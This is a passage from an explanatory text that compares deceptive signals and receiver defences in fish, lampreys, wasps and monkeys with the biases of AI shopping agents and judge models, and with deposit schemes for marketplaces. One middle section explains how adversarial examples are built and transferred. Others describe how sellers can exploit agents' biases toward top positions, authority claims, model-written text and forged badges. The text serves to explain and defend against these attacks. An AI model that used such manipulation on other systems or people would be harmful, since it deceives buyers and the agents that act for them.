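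The biologists first let females choose between two males of equal size. In species with faint bands or none, they painted a band on one male with nail varnish. Females of all six species spent more time near the male with the more conspicuous band. This included species whose males have no band, so the preference is probably older than the band.

To test feeding, the biologists kept fish without food for a day and then showed them two live tails, one banded and one plain, sticking out of small boxes rocked by a motor. Fish from species with faint bands or none bit the banded tail. *Characodon audax*, which has no band, even attacked it before a real larva of the same length. Two species with conspicuous bands, *Xenotoca variata* and *Chapalichthys pardalis*, did not bite banded tails. Across the six species, the more elaborate the males' bands were, the less females responded to the band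 as food, but their sexual response stayed strong.

### The cost to females

A female that chases tails has less time to catch larvae. *Coevolución antagonista* (Saldívar Lemus, 2010) studied this in pregnant females, which need extra food because splitfin embryos feed on their mother's secretions. Saldívar Lemus kept 15 females of each of the six species for a week in tanks with five damselfly larvae, which she replaced as the fish ate them. Each female could see two males with conspicuous bands in a neighboring tank. The females watched and followed the males, ate few larvae and lost weight, in the worst cases almost 10 percent.

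The weight loss alone is weak evidence that the band harmed the females. Every female in that experiment had banded males next to her, so the tank or the diet could have caused some of the loss. *Ameca splendens* females ate the fewest larvae, although they should have been among the least confused. Saldívar Lemus suspected that this mostly plant-eating fish had lacked suitable food.

Macías Garcia and Saldívar Lemus (2012), in *Foraging costs drive female resistance to a sensory trap*, give a clearer reason to think the band itself interferes with foraging. Females that saw the band foraged less efficiently when they were hunting food that looked like it. If the males' presence alone had distracted them, the kind of food should have mattered less. The effect was larger in some species than in others.

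### From a trap to an honest signal

Fissette and colleagues summarize how biologists have proposed that the splitfin signal evolved. Males first exploited the females' feeding response. This made females worse at foraging, so selection favored females with a higher response threshold, which ignored weak imitations. Males with brighter bands could still trigger the response, so the bands became more elaborate. Eventually females stopped treating the band as food but still used it to choose a mate.

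The evidence comes from comparing living species, so nobody has watched one population go through all these stages. Some of the fish behave as if they were partway through. *Xenotoca variata* ignored bands like those of its own males and bit the more conspicuous bands of other species, as a fish with a raised threshold would. In pilot trials, male *Ameca splendens* often bit a band when a real larva was nearby, so the separation may be incomplete in that species.

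The band now harms males. In outdoor ponds, male *Ameca splendens* had lost about 5.1 square millimeters of tissue from the end of the tail, compared with 1.6 for females. When the biologists clipped the tails of 12 males, those that regrew more tissue tended to lose more weight. A male in poor condition may be unable to maintain a large, intact band, in which case a female could use the band to judge his condition. (The section on animals that punish bluffers covers the theory of such signals.) *Deception and the origin of honest signals* (Stuart-Fox, 2005) describes this as a way for cheats to become honest. The splitfin experiments did not measure whether females that choose males with large, intact bands have more or healthier young, so the benefit to females is an inference.

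### How sea lampreys tell males from larvae

Sea lampreys are eel-shaped fish that migrate into streams to spawn. Their larvae live in the stream bed and release a compound called 3kPZS, along with other chemicals. Migrating adults follow this odor, because a stream full of larvae is evidently a good place for young. Some weeks later, mature males build nests and release 3kPZS themselves, at about a quarter of a milligram per hour, and mature females follow it to the males.

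Larvae often live just downstream of the nests or even among them. A mature female has a few days to a week to spawn before she dies, so she might not spawn in time if she followed the odor to larvae. She avoids this mistake by using another compound, PZS, which differs from 3kPZS by two hydrogen atoms. Larvae release more PZS than 3kPZS, while males release far more 3kPZS than PZS.

In *A pheromone antagonist liberates female sea lamprey from a sensory trap*, Buchinger, Scott and colleagues (2020) showed that PZS reduced the electrical response to 3kPZS in the lamprey's sense of smell. It also removed females' preference for 3kPZS when PZS was at least as concentrated. Mixing the two compounds in the proportions typical of larvae or of males was enough to reproduce females' choices between the natural odors.

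Fissette and colleagues then tested whether migrating females, which cannot yet spawn, make the same distinction. They used a 250-meter stretch of the Ocqueoc River in Michigan, where an island splits the river into two channels. A barrier downstream keeps wild lampreys out, so the water contained no other lamprey odor. At night, the researchers pumped odors into the two channels, released tagged females downstream and recorded which channel each one entered.

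The migrating females followed both the larval mixture (ten parts PZS to one part 3kPZS) and the male mixture (one part PZS to a hundred parts 3kPZS). When each channel carried a different mixture, they showed no significant preference. However, only 31 of the 140 females in that comparison entered a channel. With so few choices, even a two-to-one preference would reach statistical significance less than half the time, so the test may have missed a moderate preference.

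The females did prefer the complete odor of larvae to the complete odor of males. Fissette and colleagues suspect this is because larvae release other attractive chemicals, but they can't rule out that migrating females tell the two sources of 3kPZS apart by some compound other than PZS.

A migrating female has little reason to resist the males' odor. She isn't ready to mate, so a male can't exploit her, and a stream with males in it is probably suitable for spawning anyway. Mature females have therefore gained the ability to make a distinction that matters to them, while the older response to 3kPZS seems to have stayed the same.

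### Responding less or adding a cue

The splitfins' higher threshold and the lampreys' use of PZS are different remedies for the same weakness, and a simple example shows how much such remedies can differ in the number of genuine signals they miss. Suppose a female splitfin sees 100 yellow, quivering shapes, of which 70 are larvae and 30 are tails. If she responds to a random half of them, she avoids 15 tails but loses 35 larvae. If she instead checks for a fish's body behind each shape, and this cue rules out 90 percent of tails and 5 percent of larvae, she avoids 27 tails and loses three or four larvae.

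The first figure is a worst case, because a receiver with a real threshold rejects the weakest imitations before it rejects larvae. But that advantage disappears once the imitation is stronger than the original, as it was for the *Characodon audax* that attacked a tail before a larva. A receiver that only demands a stronger stimulus will then reject larvae first, and it also rewards males that exaggerate the imitation.

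A second cue works only while it is hard to manipulate. Mature female lampreys use PZS to avoid larvae. Larvae gain nothing by attracting these females, so they are under no pressure to hide their PZS, and the cue has not been tested against deception.

In the Great Lakes, where sea lampreys are an invasive pest, people have supplied one. *Synergistic behavioral antagonists of a sex pheromone reduce reproduction* reports that a synthetic relative of PZS made females less attracted to 3kPZS, and that the effect was stronger when researchers mixed the synthetic compound with extra PZS. In a stream test, such a mixture kept females from finding a nest that released the full male odor, so the cue that protects them from false attractions was used to make them reject a genuine signal.

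### Preferences that nobody selected for

Splitfins already responded to yellow, quivering shapes because such shapes were food. A receiver can also respond to something that has never been useful to it. In 1993 the zoologists Magnus Enquist and Anthony Arak studied this with artificial neural networks, programs that turn an input into an output through layers of adjustable connections. According to Down To Earth's *Turning on the sexually fastidious female*, the input represented a male bird with a tail of a certain length, and the strength of the output represented a female's response. A procedure modeled on natural selection trained the network to recognize males.

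The trained networks also responded to patterns that were not in their training, including exaggerated versions of the males they were trained on. Biologists call such responses hidden preferences. To see how they arise, suppose a simpler receiver has to accept tails of length 6 and reject tails of length 4. It can do this perfectly by using a tail's length as its score and accepting any score above 5. A tail of length 9 then scores higher than any real male's, and because training never included such a tail, nothing in training lowered the response to it.

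*An exaggerated preference for simple neural network models of signal evolution?* (1995) objected that networks this small may not behave like animals' recognition systems. For example, they may respond differently to exaggerated versions of a natural stimulus, which real animals sometimes respond to strongly. Researchers who relaxed the assumptions of a 1994 simulation also concluded that its networks had preferred uniform patterns, not symmetry, as first reported. The simulations show that a recognition system can have preferences it was not selected to have, but they are poor evidence of which preferences a bird has.

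The first conclusion is the relevant one for AI, because the receivers are themselves neural networks. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a network misjudge it. An image classifier may label a photograph correctly, then mislabel it after changes too faint for a person to see.

In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues explained how such small changes can have large effects. Suppose a classifier computes a score by multiplying the brightness of each pixel, x, by a weight, w, and adding the results:

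score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

An attacker can raise each pixel with a positive weight by a small amount ε and lower each pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. Every change then pushes the score up, by a total of

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

If an image has 10,000 pixels and the weights average 0.01 in size, the sum in brackets is 100. A change of 1 percent of the brightness range then moves the score by 1, which may be enough to change the label. Real networks are more complex, but they respond to small changes similarly enough for the method to work.

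Hidden preferences and adversarial examples both arise because training checks a network's responses on only a small part of the possible inputs. They differ in how a deceiver finds the weakness. Male birds vary at random, and the variants that attract females leave more offspring. An attacker with a copy of a network can calculate which change to an input will work best. An attacker without a copy can practice on another network, because adversarial examples that work on one network often work on others.

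### Biases of AI buyers and judges

The biases of shopping agents usually resemble sensory traps more than adversarial examples, because people can see the features that trigger them and many of those features are useful in other settings. For example, search engines tend to put relevant results near the top, and a badge from a careful testing body is evidence of quality.

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop and had agents based on different models choose products in it. They varied position, price, ratings and badges at random to measure each one's effect separately. All the models favored products in the top row, but they preferred different columns. A "sponsored" tag made a product less likely to be chosen, and an endorsement from the platform made it more likely. When another AI system made small changes to a seller's product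 description, some products gained substantial market share.

Claimed authority can also have a large effect, as it did in the tests by Chen and colleagues. The price premiums that Buecheler and colleagues measured suggest how much such biases could cost the office. The strongest sentence had a premium of 21.4 percent, so a seller using it could charge about $182 for a $150 coffee machine and the model would still choose it half the time. The weakest sentence had a premium of 1.6 percent, or $2.40 on the same machine.

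Models that judge text have similar weaknesses. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) studied a test in which one model compares the answers of two others. They found that telling the same model to answer briefly or at length could move its win rate from about 23 to 64 percent. A statistical correction for length narrowed that range to 42 to 52 percent, which suggests that much of the difference came from length.

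Models may also prefer writing by other models. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) showed models two descriptions of each product, academic paper or film, one written by a person and one by a model, and asked them to choose. The models tended to choose the option described by a model, and human raters showed a weaker preference. A seller could therefore gain an advantage by having a model rewrite a product page, without making any false claims. These experiments used models that are now old, so the direction of the biases is more informative than their size.

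### Training a bias away

Developers can try to remove a bias through training. To reduce the effect of position, they can show a model the same products in different orders and reward it for making the same choice each time. To reduce the effect of length, they can reward it for preferring a short correct answer to a long, padded one.

Such training can have the same drawback as the splitfins' higher threshold. A model that learns to disregard position also disregards the useful information in a search engine's ranking. One that learns to mark down long answers may choose a shorter one that leaves out something important. And if a model learns to ignore the claim that 10,000 customers chose a product, it will also ignore it when it is true.

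The cautionary prompt in the shopping tests by Bi and colleagues caused a related problem, although it was an instruction rather than training. With the prompt, bare assertions kept 67 percent of their original success rate, while claims with apparent ratings and certificates kept 76 percent. The prompt therefore slightly increased the relative advantage of the more elaborate fakes. A seller facing such an agent would have more reason to invest in forged certificates, much as a male splitfin facing a more resistant female benefits from a brighter band.

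Training also covers only the features developers have thought of. A model trained to ignore six persuasive sentences may still respond to a seventh. More basically, the office probably uses a commercial model that it can't retrain.

### Hiding the feature

The office can still use ordinary software to shuffle the products before the model reads them, so that no seller gains by being at the top of the original list. But shuffling alone doesn't improve the choice, because if position affects the outcome, the agent now picks a machine partly at random.

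Asking about each pair twice, once in each order, is more informative than randomizing the order once. Suppose the agent compares two machines at a time, and in 30 percent of pairs it chooses whichever comes first. With one random order, it chooses the worse machine in half of those pairs, or 15 percent of all pairs. If it compares every pair in both orders, its two answers conflict in those 30 percent. The program can then treat the pair as a tie and choose the cheaper machine or ask someone in the office. This doubles the number of comparisons, but it shows which pairs the agent can't compare reliably.

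Wording is harder to hide than position. One method is to have a separate model copy a few facts from each page into a table, such as the price, capacity, model number and length of warranty. The model that chooses sees only the table, so the pages' length, style and persuasive sentences can't influence it. But the table leaves out anything that has no column, such as a reviewer's remark that the machine leaks, and the model can't tell from the table whether the warranty listed is real.

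When a feature can't be hidden, its average effect can sometimes be subtracted, as Dubois and colleagues did with length. Estimating that effect takes many comparisons, so the method suits a developer ranking models better than an office buying one coffee machine.

### Adding a second cue for the agent

A badge or sales figure can be useful when it is true, so hiding it would lose information. The lampreys' remedy suits these features better. The agent can let a badge influence which pages it reads, because a mistake there does little harm. Before the agent pays, ordinary software can check whether the testing body's own register lists that exact product model, and remove the badge from the final comparison if it doesn't. The agent then doesn't have to distrust badges in general.

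Following a male's odor is safe for a lamprey only because it does her little harm while she is migrating, and the agent's first response to a badge has to be equally harmless. A check before payment can prevent a bad purchase, but if false badges have filled the shortlist, it can't recover the honestly advertised machines that the agent never read about.

The choice of remedy therefore depends on what a buyer could learn from the feature if nobody were exploiting it. "Nine in ten buyers keep it" and "one in ten returns it" give a buyer the same information, so software can put both into the same form before the model reads them. An honest badge would be informative, so it is worth looking up. Training is most useful for features that software can't easily remove or check, such as a confident tone in a long review that the agent has to read in full.

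The second cue also needs protection from people who want the agent to reject honest sellers. If anyone can get a machine suspended from the register by filing a complaint, a competitor can remove a genuine badge just before the office buys. In that case, the agent should ask someone in the office about any recent suspension, and reject the machine outright only if the testing body has confirmed the problem.

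## Fish and wasps that punish bluffers: making lies expensive

The defenses described so far help a receiver recognize deception or limit its damage. A receiver can also deter deception by making it do the sender more harm than good. Some fish and wasps do this by attacking rivals whose markings don't match their behavior. The theory behind such punishment began with signals that seemed too burdensome to fake.

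### Signals that only some senders can afford

In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed an explanation for displays such as the peacock's train, which seem to make survival harder. A male that survives with such a display must be in good condition, so females can trust it. Zahavi called these displays handicaps, and later argued that signals have to be wasteful to be reliable, much as people prove their wealth by spending it on things they don't need.

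Two years earlier, the economist Michael Spence had asked how employers can identify able job applicants when everyone claims to be able. In his example, a less able worker produces 1 unit of value and an able worker produces 2. Education teaches nothing useful, but each unit of it costs a less able person 1 and an able person only 1/2. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least y units of education and 1 to everyone else. Meeting the requirement then raises a worker's pay by 1, and costs a less able worker y and an able worker y/2. If y is between 1 and 2, the cost exceeds the raise only for less able workers, so only able workers get the education and employers can trust it as a signal.

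Many biologists doubted Zahavi's idea until 1990, when Alan Grafen published a mathematical model of males that signal to females. In simplified notation, a male's fitness in Grafen's main example is

R × sᵃ

Here a is the strength of his signal, and R is his reproductive success, which rises with a because females respond to the signal. His quality, s, is a number between 0 and 1, and sᵃ is his chance of surviving. Each extra unit of signal therefore multiplies that chance by s. Suppose one more unit would raise R by 60 percent. A male with s = 0.7 would multiply his fitness by 1.6 × 0.7, or 1.12, so he gains by signaling more. A male with s = 0.5 would multiply his by 1.6 × 0.5, or 0.8, so he does better keeping the weaker signal.

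Spence's workers and Grafen's males both satisfy a separating condition, so called because it makes the two kinds of sender behave differently:

honest sender: cost of the signal < gain from the signal

dishonest sender: cost of the signal > gain from the signal

### The cost of cheating

Grafen took his model as support for Zahavi, and the handicap principle became the standard textbook explanation of honest signals. Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025), in *A general signalling theory*, argue that Grafen misread his own result. In the example above, the stronger male's extra unit of signal raises his fitness by 12 percent, so it isn't wasteful. The weaker male stays honest because he would lose more by exaggerating than he would gain, regardless of how much the stronger male gives up to signal.

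Later models completely separated what honest senders lose by signaling from what cheaters would lose. At an equilibrium, where neither senders nor receivers would gain by changing what they do, honest senders may lose nothing by signaling, provided that cheaters would lose more than they gained. A large loss from signaling also doesn't guarantee honesty. If strong and weak males lose the same amount by signaling and gain the same amount from it, they all do best with the same signal, and females learn nothing from it.

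Signalers can also differ in how much they gain. In models of begging by young birds, calling may take the same effort from every chick, but a hungry chick benefits more from a meal. Calling is then worth the effort only for hungry chicks.

Számadó and his coauthors prefer to speak of trade-offs instead of costs, because a sender's decision depends on what it gives up relative to what it gets. They cite a 2022 experiment in which people played versions of a signaling game where the honest signal was costly, free or even profitable. People signaled honestly in every version where different kinds of sender faced different trade-offs.

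*Why not lie*, an experiment with pairs of blue jays, seems to support the older view. When the two birds' interests conflicted, the signaling bird often deceived its partner if it lost little by signaling, and did so much less as it lost more. When the birds had a common interest, they were honest however much they lost by signaling. But making every signal more of a loss also does this to false ones, so the result fits the revised theory if the increase made false signals not worth sending while true ones still were.

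Some of this dispute is about words. Hurd observes that the cost that prevents exaggeration looks just like a handicap, except that nobody actually incurs it. For designers, though, it matters which cost deters lying. Suppose an honest message gains a seller $0.50 and a lie gains $2. Charging everyone $1 per message makes signals costly, but honest sellers then lose $0.50 on each message and stop sending them, while liars still make $1 and keep lying.

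### Cichlids that attack a misleading face

Cheating can harm the cheater even when the signal itself takes almost no effort, because receivers can punish it. Biologists call a signal conventional if its meaning could in principle be swapped with that of another signal. Hurd's example is a raised middle finger, which takes no more effort than a raised thumb. Such a signal doesn't in itself prevent a weak animal from using it to look strong.

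The Princess of Burundi cichlid, a fish from Lake Tanganyika, has a black stripe on its face that it can darken or fade within seconds by moving pigment in its skin. In *Real-time social selection maintains honesty of a dynamic visual signal* (2017), Bachmann, Cortesi and colleagues first staged 20 fights between fish of the same sex and similar size. Winners ended with a dark stripe, while the losers' stripes faded. The stripe at the start did not predict who would win, so it seems to indicate a fish's current readiness to fight rather than its strength.

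The researchers then darkened some stripes, paled others, and gave some fish a sham treatment that left the stripe unchanged. Each fish faced a mirror in two of these three conditions, so it saw a rival of exactly its own size with the same stripe. Fish attacked a reflection with a darkened stripe 2.6 times as often as one with a normal stripe, and one with a paled stripe 1.5 times as often. They also attacked the darkened stripe sooner than the normal one, but the difference in timing for the paled stripe was too small to be statistically reliable.

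Bachmann and colleagues conclude that the fish punish both exaggeration and understatement. A fish that only feared dark stripes would have attacked reflections with darkened stripes least. However, the altered stripes were darker or paler than those of any untreated fish, so the fish may have reacted partly to an unfamiliar face. A reflection also copies every move and never gives way, so the experiment measures the urge to attack but can't show how much a real bluffer would lose or whether it would stop bluffing.

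### Paper wasps with painted faces

Female *Polistes dominula* paper wasps fight for rank in spring, when several queens may found a nest together. The highest-ranking queen produces most of the young. The wasps have black markings on their yellow faces, and in North American populations, queens with more broken, irregular markings tend to be larger and rank higher. Biologists did not find this pattern among nest-founding queens in one Italian population. The facial markings contain less than 1 percent of a wasp's black pigment, so a weak wasp could probably make enough pigment for a strong wasp's markings.

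Tibbetts and Dale (2004) tested what prevents bluffing in *A socially enforced signal of quality in a paper wasp*. They painted some wasps' faces to make the markings more or less broken, and painted others without changing the pattern. Milius reports in *Paper wasps object to dishonest face spots* that ordinary wasps fought unusually long with rivals whose markings had changed. Paint that preserved the pattern did not make fights worse, so the paint itself was not the cause.

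The 2004 experiment did not show how a wasp could tell that a stranger's face was false. Tibbetts and Izzo (2010), in *Social Punishment of Dishonest Signalers Caused by Mismatch between Signal and Behavior*, proposed that the wasp compares the face with the stranger's behavior. To test this, they altered face and behavior separately. They painted some wasps with the markings of the top quarter of the population. They made some wasps behave more dominantly by giving them six doses of a substance that acts like juvenile hormone, an insect hormone linked to dominance. Each treated wasp then spent two hours with an untreated stranger of almost the same weight. The 81 trials covered four combinations of treatments.

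| Face | Behavior | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Little aggression, stable ranks |
| Stronger | Unchanged | More aggression from the rival, ranks more likely to reverse |
| Unchanged | More dominant | No extra aggression, but the rival was less likely to submit |
| Stronger | More dominant | Little aggression, stable ranks |

The last row is the most informative because these wasps would have suffered as much as the bluffers in the second row if wasps attacked every rival with a strong face. Webster, Ligon and Leighton (2018) note in *Social costs are an underappreciated force for honest signalling in animal aggregations* that such indiscriminate attacks could also keep signals honest, if weak animals suffered more from them. They consider the paper wasps the best evidence that animals punish the mismatch itself. They also describe veiled chameleons, which received more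 attacks after researchers altered their colors so that they no longer matched their behavior.

In most species, researchers haven't tested whether the same aggression harms weak animals more than strong ones. Without that comparison, attacks on conspicuous rivals don't show that the separating condition holds.

### The cost of punishing

A wasp that attacks a bluffer uses time and energy and may get hurt. If only other wasps benefited, selection would favor those that left the fighting to others. Tibbetts and Izzo argue that the attacker herself benefits. A rival who looks strong but behaves weakly may be beatable. By continuing to fight, the attacker can find out, and can gain a higher rank than if she had trusted the rival's face. Punishment is then a by-product of testing the rival.

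Hormone measurements fit this account. *Dishonesty is aggressively punished in the world of paper wasps* (2016) describes an experiment by Tibbetts and colleagues in which painted bluffers again received more aggression than control wasps. Receiving aggression lowered a wasp's juvenile hormone right after the contest, while the hormone rose in wasps that had fought bluffers. Juvenile hormone is linked to fertility as well as dominance, so a bluffer may lose offspring and her opponent may gain some, but the researchers did not follow the wasps long enough to count them. Neither this experiment nor the one in 2010 measured what the punisher lost by fighting, so her net gain is still an inference.

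Wasps also don't test every rival. In short contests over something of little value, they rely on a rival's face alone, even when it is false. They challenge the rival when the contest is longer or the prize is worth more. An AI agent would behave similarly if it required more evidence before paying than before reading a message.

Punishment may not eliminate deception, even when it benefits the punisher. Clark and Kimbrough (2017), in *Social structure, opportunistic punishment and the evolution of honest signaling*, simulated 3,000 agents in three classes of fighting strength. At the start, 85 percent of the agents were liars. An agent received a signal of its opponent's strength and decided whether to fight. The winner took a share of the loser's resources, and a larger share if the loser had lied. A winner from the middle strength class took 50 percent from an honest loser and 75 percent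 from a dishonest one. Copies of more successful members of the same class replaced agents that ran out of resources. Lying died out only under severe punishment. Under somewhat milder punishment, it persisted at rates that differed between the classes.

### Job applications that anyone can write

Signals that rely on the effort of producing them have a weakness that signals backed by punishment lack. Webster and colleagues note that selection favors animals that can produce the same display with less effort. As the display gets easier for every animal, it becomes less useful for telling strong animals from weak ones. Language models have similarly made good writing easier to produce, and so less useful for judging the writer.

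In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where employers hire people for single tasks. Applicants name a price and write a short proposal. The researchers used a language model to score how closely each proposal fitted the job, and click records to estimate how long the applicant had spent on it.

Before language models were in wide use, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved an applicant's chance of being hired as much as a $26 lower price did, in a market where prices ranged from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value such proposals, because applicants who put more effort into them were more likely to complete the job. In the study's model of this market, as in Spence's, able workers could write a good proposal with less effort.

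After language models spread, employers were willing to pay much less for a tailored proposal, and the score no longer predicted whether the person hired would finish the job. Among proposals written with the website's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones had taken less effort on average.

Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which proposals carry no information. Employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19 percent less often than before, and workers from the bottom fifth 14 percent more often. Without the signal, applicants competed mainly on price, and able workers tended to ask for more. Other information could not replace the proposals, since visible characteristics such as a worker's rating on the site explained only about 3 percent of the differences in ability. Able workers lost the most, while employers as a group gained by less than 1 percent because they also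 paid 5 percent less.

These percentages come from the simulation, not from observed hiring, but the drop in the proposals' value appears in the data. An agent choosing a coffee machine from well-written product pages is in a similar position to the employers. A careful, specific description used to be some evidence that the seller knew the product, but now a model can write one for a machine that doesn't exist.

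An application fee would not restore the signal that tailored letters once gave. Those letters distinguished able applicants because able people could write them with less effort, but a $5 fee is the same for everyone. If employers can't tell applicants apart, able and less able applicants also have the same chance of getting the job, so the fee deters both groups equally.

### Fees and computational work

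A flat fee can still deter senders who gain very little from each message. Suppose a bulk advertiser earns a tenth of a cent per message sent to purchasing agents, while an honest seller earns $0.50 on each of a few well-chosen ones. A one-cent fee would make the bulk messages unprofitable but hardly affect the honest seller, who, like a hungry chick, gains more from each signal.

The fee has to grow with whatever the sender increases to earn more. If a false web page earns two cents from each agent that reads it, 1,000 readers bring in $20, and a $1 fee for publishing the page changes little. The open web also has nobody to collect such a fee, so fees are practical mainly where someone controls access, as in a marketplace or an agent's own inbox.

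Receivers can require senders to spend computer time instead of money. In 1992 the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed that anyone sending an email should first have to solve a small puzzle, which takes a computer a few seconds and which the receiver can check almost instantly. But senders with fast hardware need less time to solve the puzzle, and criminals who use other people's computers need none of their own. The puzzle can therefore reverse the separating condition, because it may burden dishonest senders less than honest ones. In 2004 Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton calculated that puzzles hard enough to stop spam would also stop many legitimate senders.

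### Deposits that only liars expect to lose

A deposit is closer to the wasps' punishment, because an honest sender usually gets it back. Suppose a marketplace takes a deposit with every offer and keeps the deposit if it finds a false claim. A seller gains $0.50 from an honest offer and $2 from a lie, and keeps the $2 even if the marketplace later discovers the lie. The marketplace catches one lie in four and wrongly keeps the deposit on 1 percent of honest offers.

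A liar gains $2 per lie but loses a quarter of the deposit on average, so lying is unprofitable if the deposit is above $8. An honest seller earns $0.50 but loses 1 percent of the deposit on average, so honest selling is profitable if the deposit is below $50. With a $10 deposit, on average, an honest seller keeps $0.40 and a liar loses $0.50 per lie.

In general, let G be the gain from a lie, B the gain from an honest offer, h the share of lies caught and f the share of honest offers wrongly penalized. The deposit D has to satisfy

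G / h < D < B / f

If the marketplace catches fewer lies, the lower limit rises toward the upper one. The table uses the same gains as before.

| Lies caught | Deposit must exceed | Upper limit, 1% wrongly penalized | Upper limit, 5% wrongly penalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $4 | $50 | $10 |
| 25% | $8 | $50 | $10 |
| 10% | $20 | $50 | $10 |
| 4% | $50 | $50 | $10 |
| 2% | $100 | $50 | $10 |

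If the marketplace catches 4 percent of lies, no deposit will both deter liars and keep honest sellers. If it also wrongly penalizes 5 percent of honest offers, the same is true even when it catches 20 percent of lies.

Rearranging the formula shows that a workable deposit exists only if h / f is greater than G / B. The ratio h / f is how many times more likely a lie is to be penalized than an honest offer, which is the likelihood ratio from the threshold rule. In the example, h / f is 25 and G / B is 4, so the condition holds. If a marketplace's detection is too poor to meet this condition, harsher penalties only drive out honest sellers faster.

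Losing the deposit must also affect whoever can change the sender's behavior. Forfeited deposits will change a selling agent's wording only if its training penalizes the agent for them, or if its owner notices them and intervenes.

### Claims that a penalty can reach

The share of lies caught depends on what sellers say. "Holds two liters" is easy to test, but "makes wonderful coffee" is hard to prove false. Marsili (2025), in *How online misinformation works*, applies costly signaling to human speech and describes how people phrase risky messages so they can later deny having meant them. He also notes that a confident statement persuades more than a hedged one but damages the speaker's reputation more if it is wrong.

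A seller facing penalties would switch from checkable lies to vague praise. The marketplace can respond by attaching deposits to specific claims in a fixed format, like those the trading agents exchanged in Bańka and Chudziak's experiment. The purchasing agent can then ignore praise that isn't backed by a deposit.

Passing on someone else's claim is another way to avoid responsibility. Marsili's example is reposting on social media, which spreads a message that the reposter can still disown. A shop that displays false customer reviews can disown them too. But if the shop lost its deposit over every false review on its page, a competitor could ruin it by writing some. The deposit should therefore cover only the shop's own signed statements.

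### Paying those who catch liars

An office that receives a bad coffee machine has little reason to file a complaint if only later buyers benefit. The marketplace can reward the office for complaining by paying it part of the forfeited deposit. Similarly, a wasp that exposes a bluffer may gain rank.

The reward also tempts people to accuse honest sellers. A wasp has to win the fight to benefit, so she gains little by challenging a rival who really is strong. A marketplace can create a similar risk by requiring a small deposit from the accuser. Suppose a successful complaint earns $8 and one baseless complaint in 100 succeeds. A baseless complaint then earns the accuser $0.08 on average. If accusers also forfeit a $0.10 deposit whenever a complaint fails, they lose about $0.02 on average instead. A buyer with good evidence, whose complaint succeeds nine times in ten, still gains about $7.19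 on average.

The marketplace should not profit from penalties. If it decides which claims are false and also keeps the money, it earns more by penalizing honest sellers too.

### Poor honest sellers and rich liars

The limits of $8 and $50 rest on the assumption that every seller can spare the money until the marketplace returns it. Suppose a small, honest seller has to borrow the $10 deposit at 2 percent a month, and the marketplace holds it for three months. The interest is $0.60, more than the $0.40 that an honest offer earns after the occasional wrongful penalty, so the seller withdraws. A larger competitor with cash stays, which means the deposit now partly separates rich sellers from poor ones. If the marketplace returned the money after one month, the interest would be $0.20 and the small seller could stay.

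Rich sellers can gain more from the same lie. If one false claim influences 100 purchases, it may earn $200 instead of $2, and at 25 percent detection only a deposit above $800 would deter it. The marketplace can address this by setting deposits in proportion to sales. An honest claim that influences 100 purchases also earns 100 times as much, so the upper limit on the deposit rises to $5,000, leaving a workable range between $800 and $5,000.

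A rich liar can also afford to experiment. With a deposit of $8.50, a lie loses about $0.13 on average, so a seller can test 100 different lies for about $12.50. If the seller finds a kind of lie that the marketplace catches only once in 20 times, it can repeat it for an average profit of nearly $1.60. A $40 deposit would remove that profit and raise the cost of the 100 tests to $800, but it would also take $0.40 of the $0.50 that an honest offer earns, before any interest.

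Strength can protect liars among animals too. In Clark and Kimbrough's simulation, a liar received the extra penalty only if it lost a fight, and agents of the strongest class could lose only to one another. Sellers can also escape punishment by opening a new account, whereas a wasp can't change her face after a defeat. A marketplace should therefore take the money in advance rather than rely on fining the seller afterward.

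For purchases, the marketplace can hold the buyer's payment until the office has received and tried the coffee machine. This avoids much of the conflict between deterring rich liars and keeping poor honest sellers, because the seller has $200 at stake without needing cash for a deposit. A fraudster who never delivers the machine gains nothing. Honest sellers still have to wait for their money, so the trial should be short. Holding the payment doesn't deter sellers who lie to damage a competitor, because they aren't trying to get paid.

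## Alarm calls: whom to believe

A marketplace can make lying unprofitable by keeping the deposits of sellers it catches. A receiver that can't punish a sender can still stop believing it after being misled. The receiver then has to decide how widely to apply its distrust, for example whether to believe the same sender about something else. Animals face this problem with alarm calls. A listener may die if it ignores a true alarm, but it loses much of its food if it responds to every false one.

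### Vervet monkeys and unreliable callers

Vervet monkeys, which live in groups in Africa, have different alarm calls for different predators. *Function and Intention in the Calls of Non-Human Primates* (Cheney and Seyfarth, 1996) describes how a leopard alarm sends listeners up into the trees, while an eagle alarm makes them look up or run into bushes. A recording of either call has the same effect when there is no predator nearby.

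This allowed the two researchers to make a caller seem unreliable. In experiments first published in 1988, they repeatedly played one monkey's leopard alarm to a listener while no leopard was around. The listener soon stopped responding to it. When they played the same monkey's eagle alarm, she responded as strongly as if an eagle had appeared.

Distrust did carry over between calls with similar meanings. Female vervets often give a long trill, the "wrr", when a neighboring group enters their range, and a "chutter" when the encounter becomes aggressive. Listeners that had stopped responding to one monkey's wrr responded just as weakly to her chutter. The two calls sound different, as the leopard and eagle alarms do, so the listeners must have compared them by meaning.

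In these comparisons both calls came from the same monkey, so a listener might have lost interest in the subject of the calls rather than in the caller. But monkeys do connect calls with particular callers. Seyfarth and Cheney (2003), in *Signalers and Receivers in Animal Communication*, describe playing a grunt to a female baboon after a higher-ranking female had attacked her. She became more willing to approach her attacker if the grunt was the attacker's, but not if it came from a female who had not been involved.

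Adult vervets also tend to check an infant's alarm before repeating it. Infants often give eagle alarms for harmless birds such as pigeons. Nearby adults typically look up but rarely repeat these false alarms. When the infant has seen a real predator, the adults often call too. Looking up takes only a moment and keeps most of the infants' mistakes from spreading through the group.

The vervets' limited distrust makes sense if the caller made a mistake, because a monkey that is bad at recognizing leopards may still be good at recognizing eagles. It makes less sense if the caller lied. A seller who invents a warranty has the same reason to invent a safety certificate, even though the two claims mean different things. A purchasing agent should therefore extend its distrust to every claim the seller could have invented for the same reason.

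### Drongos that steal with false alarms

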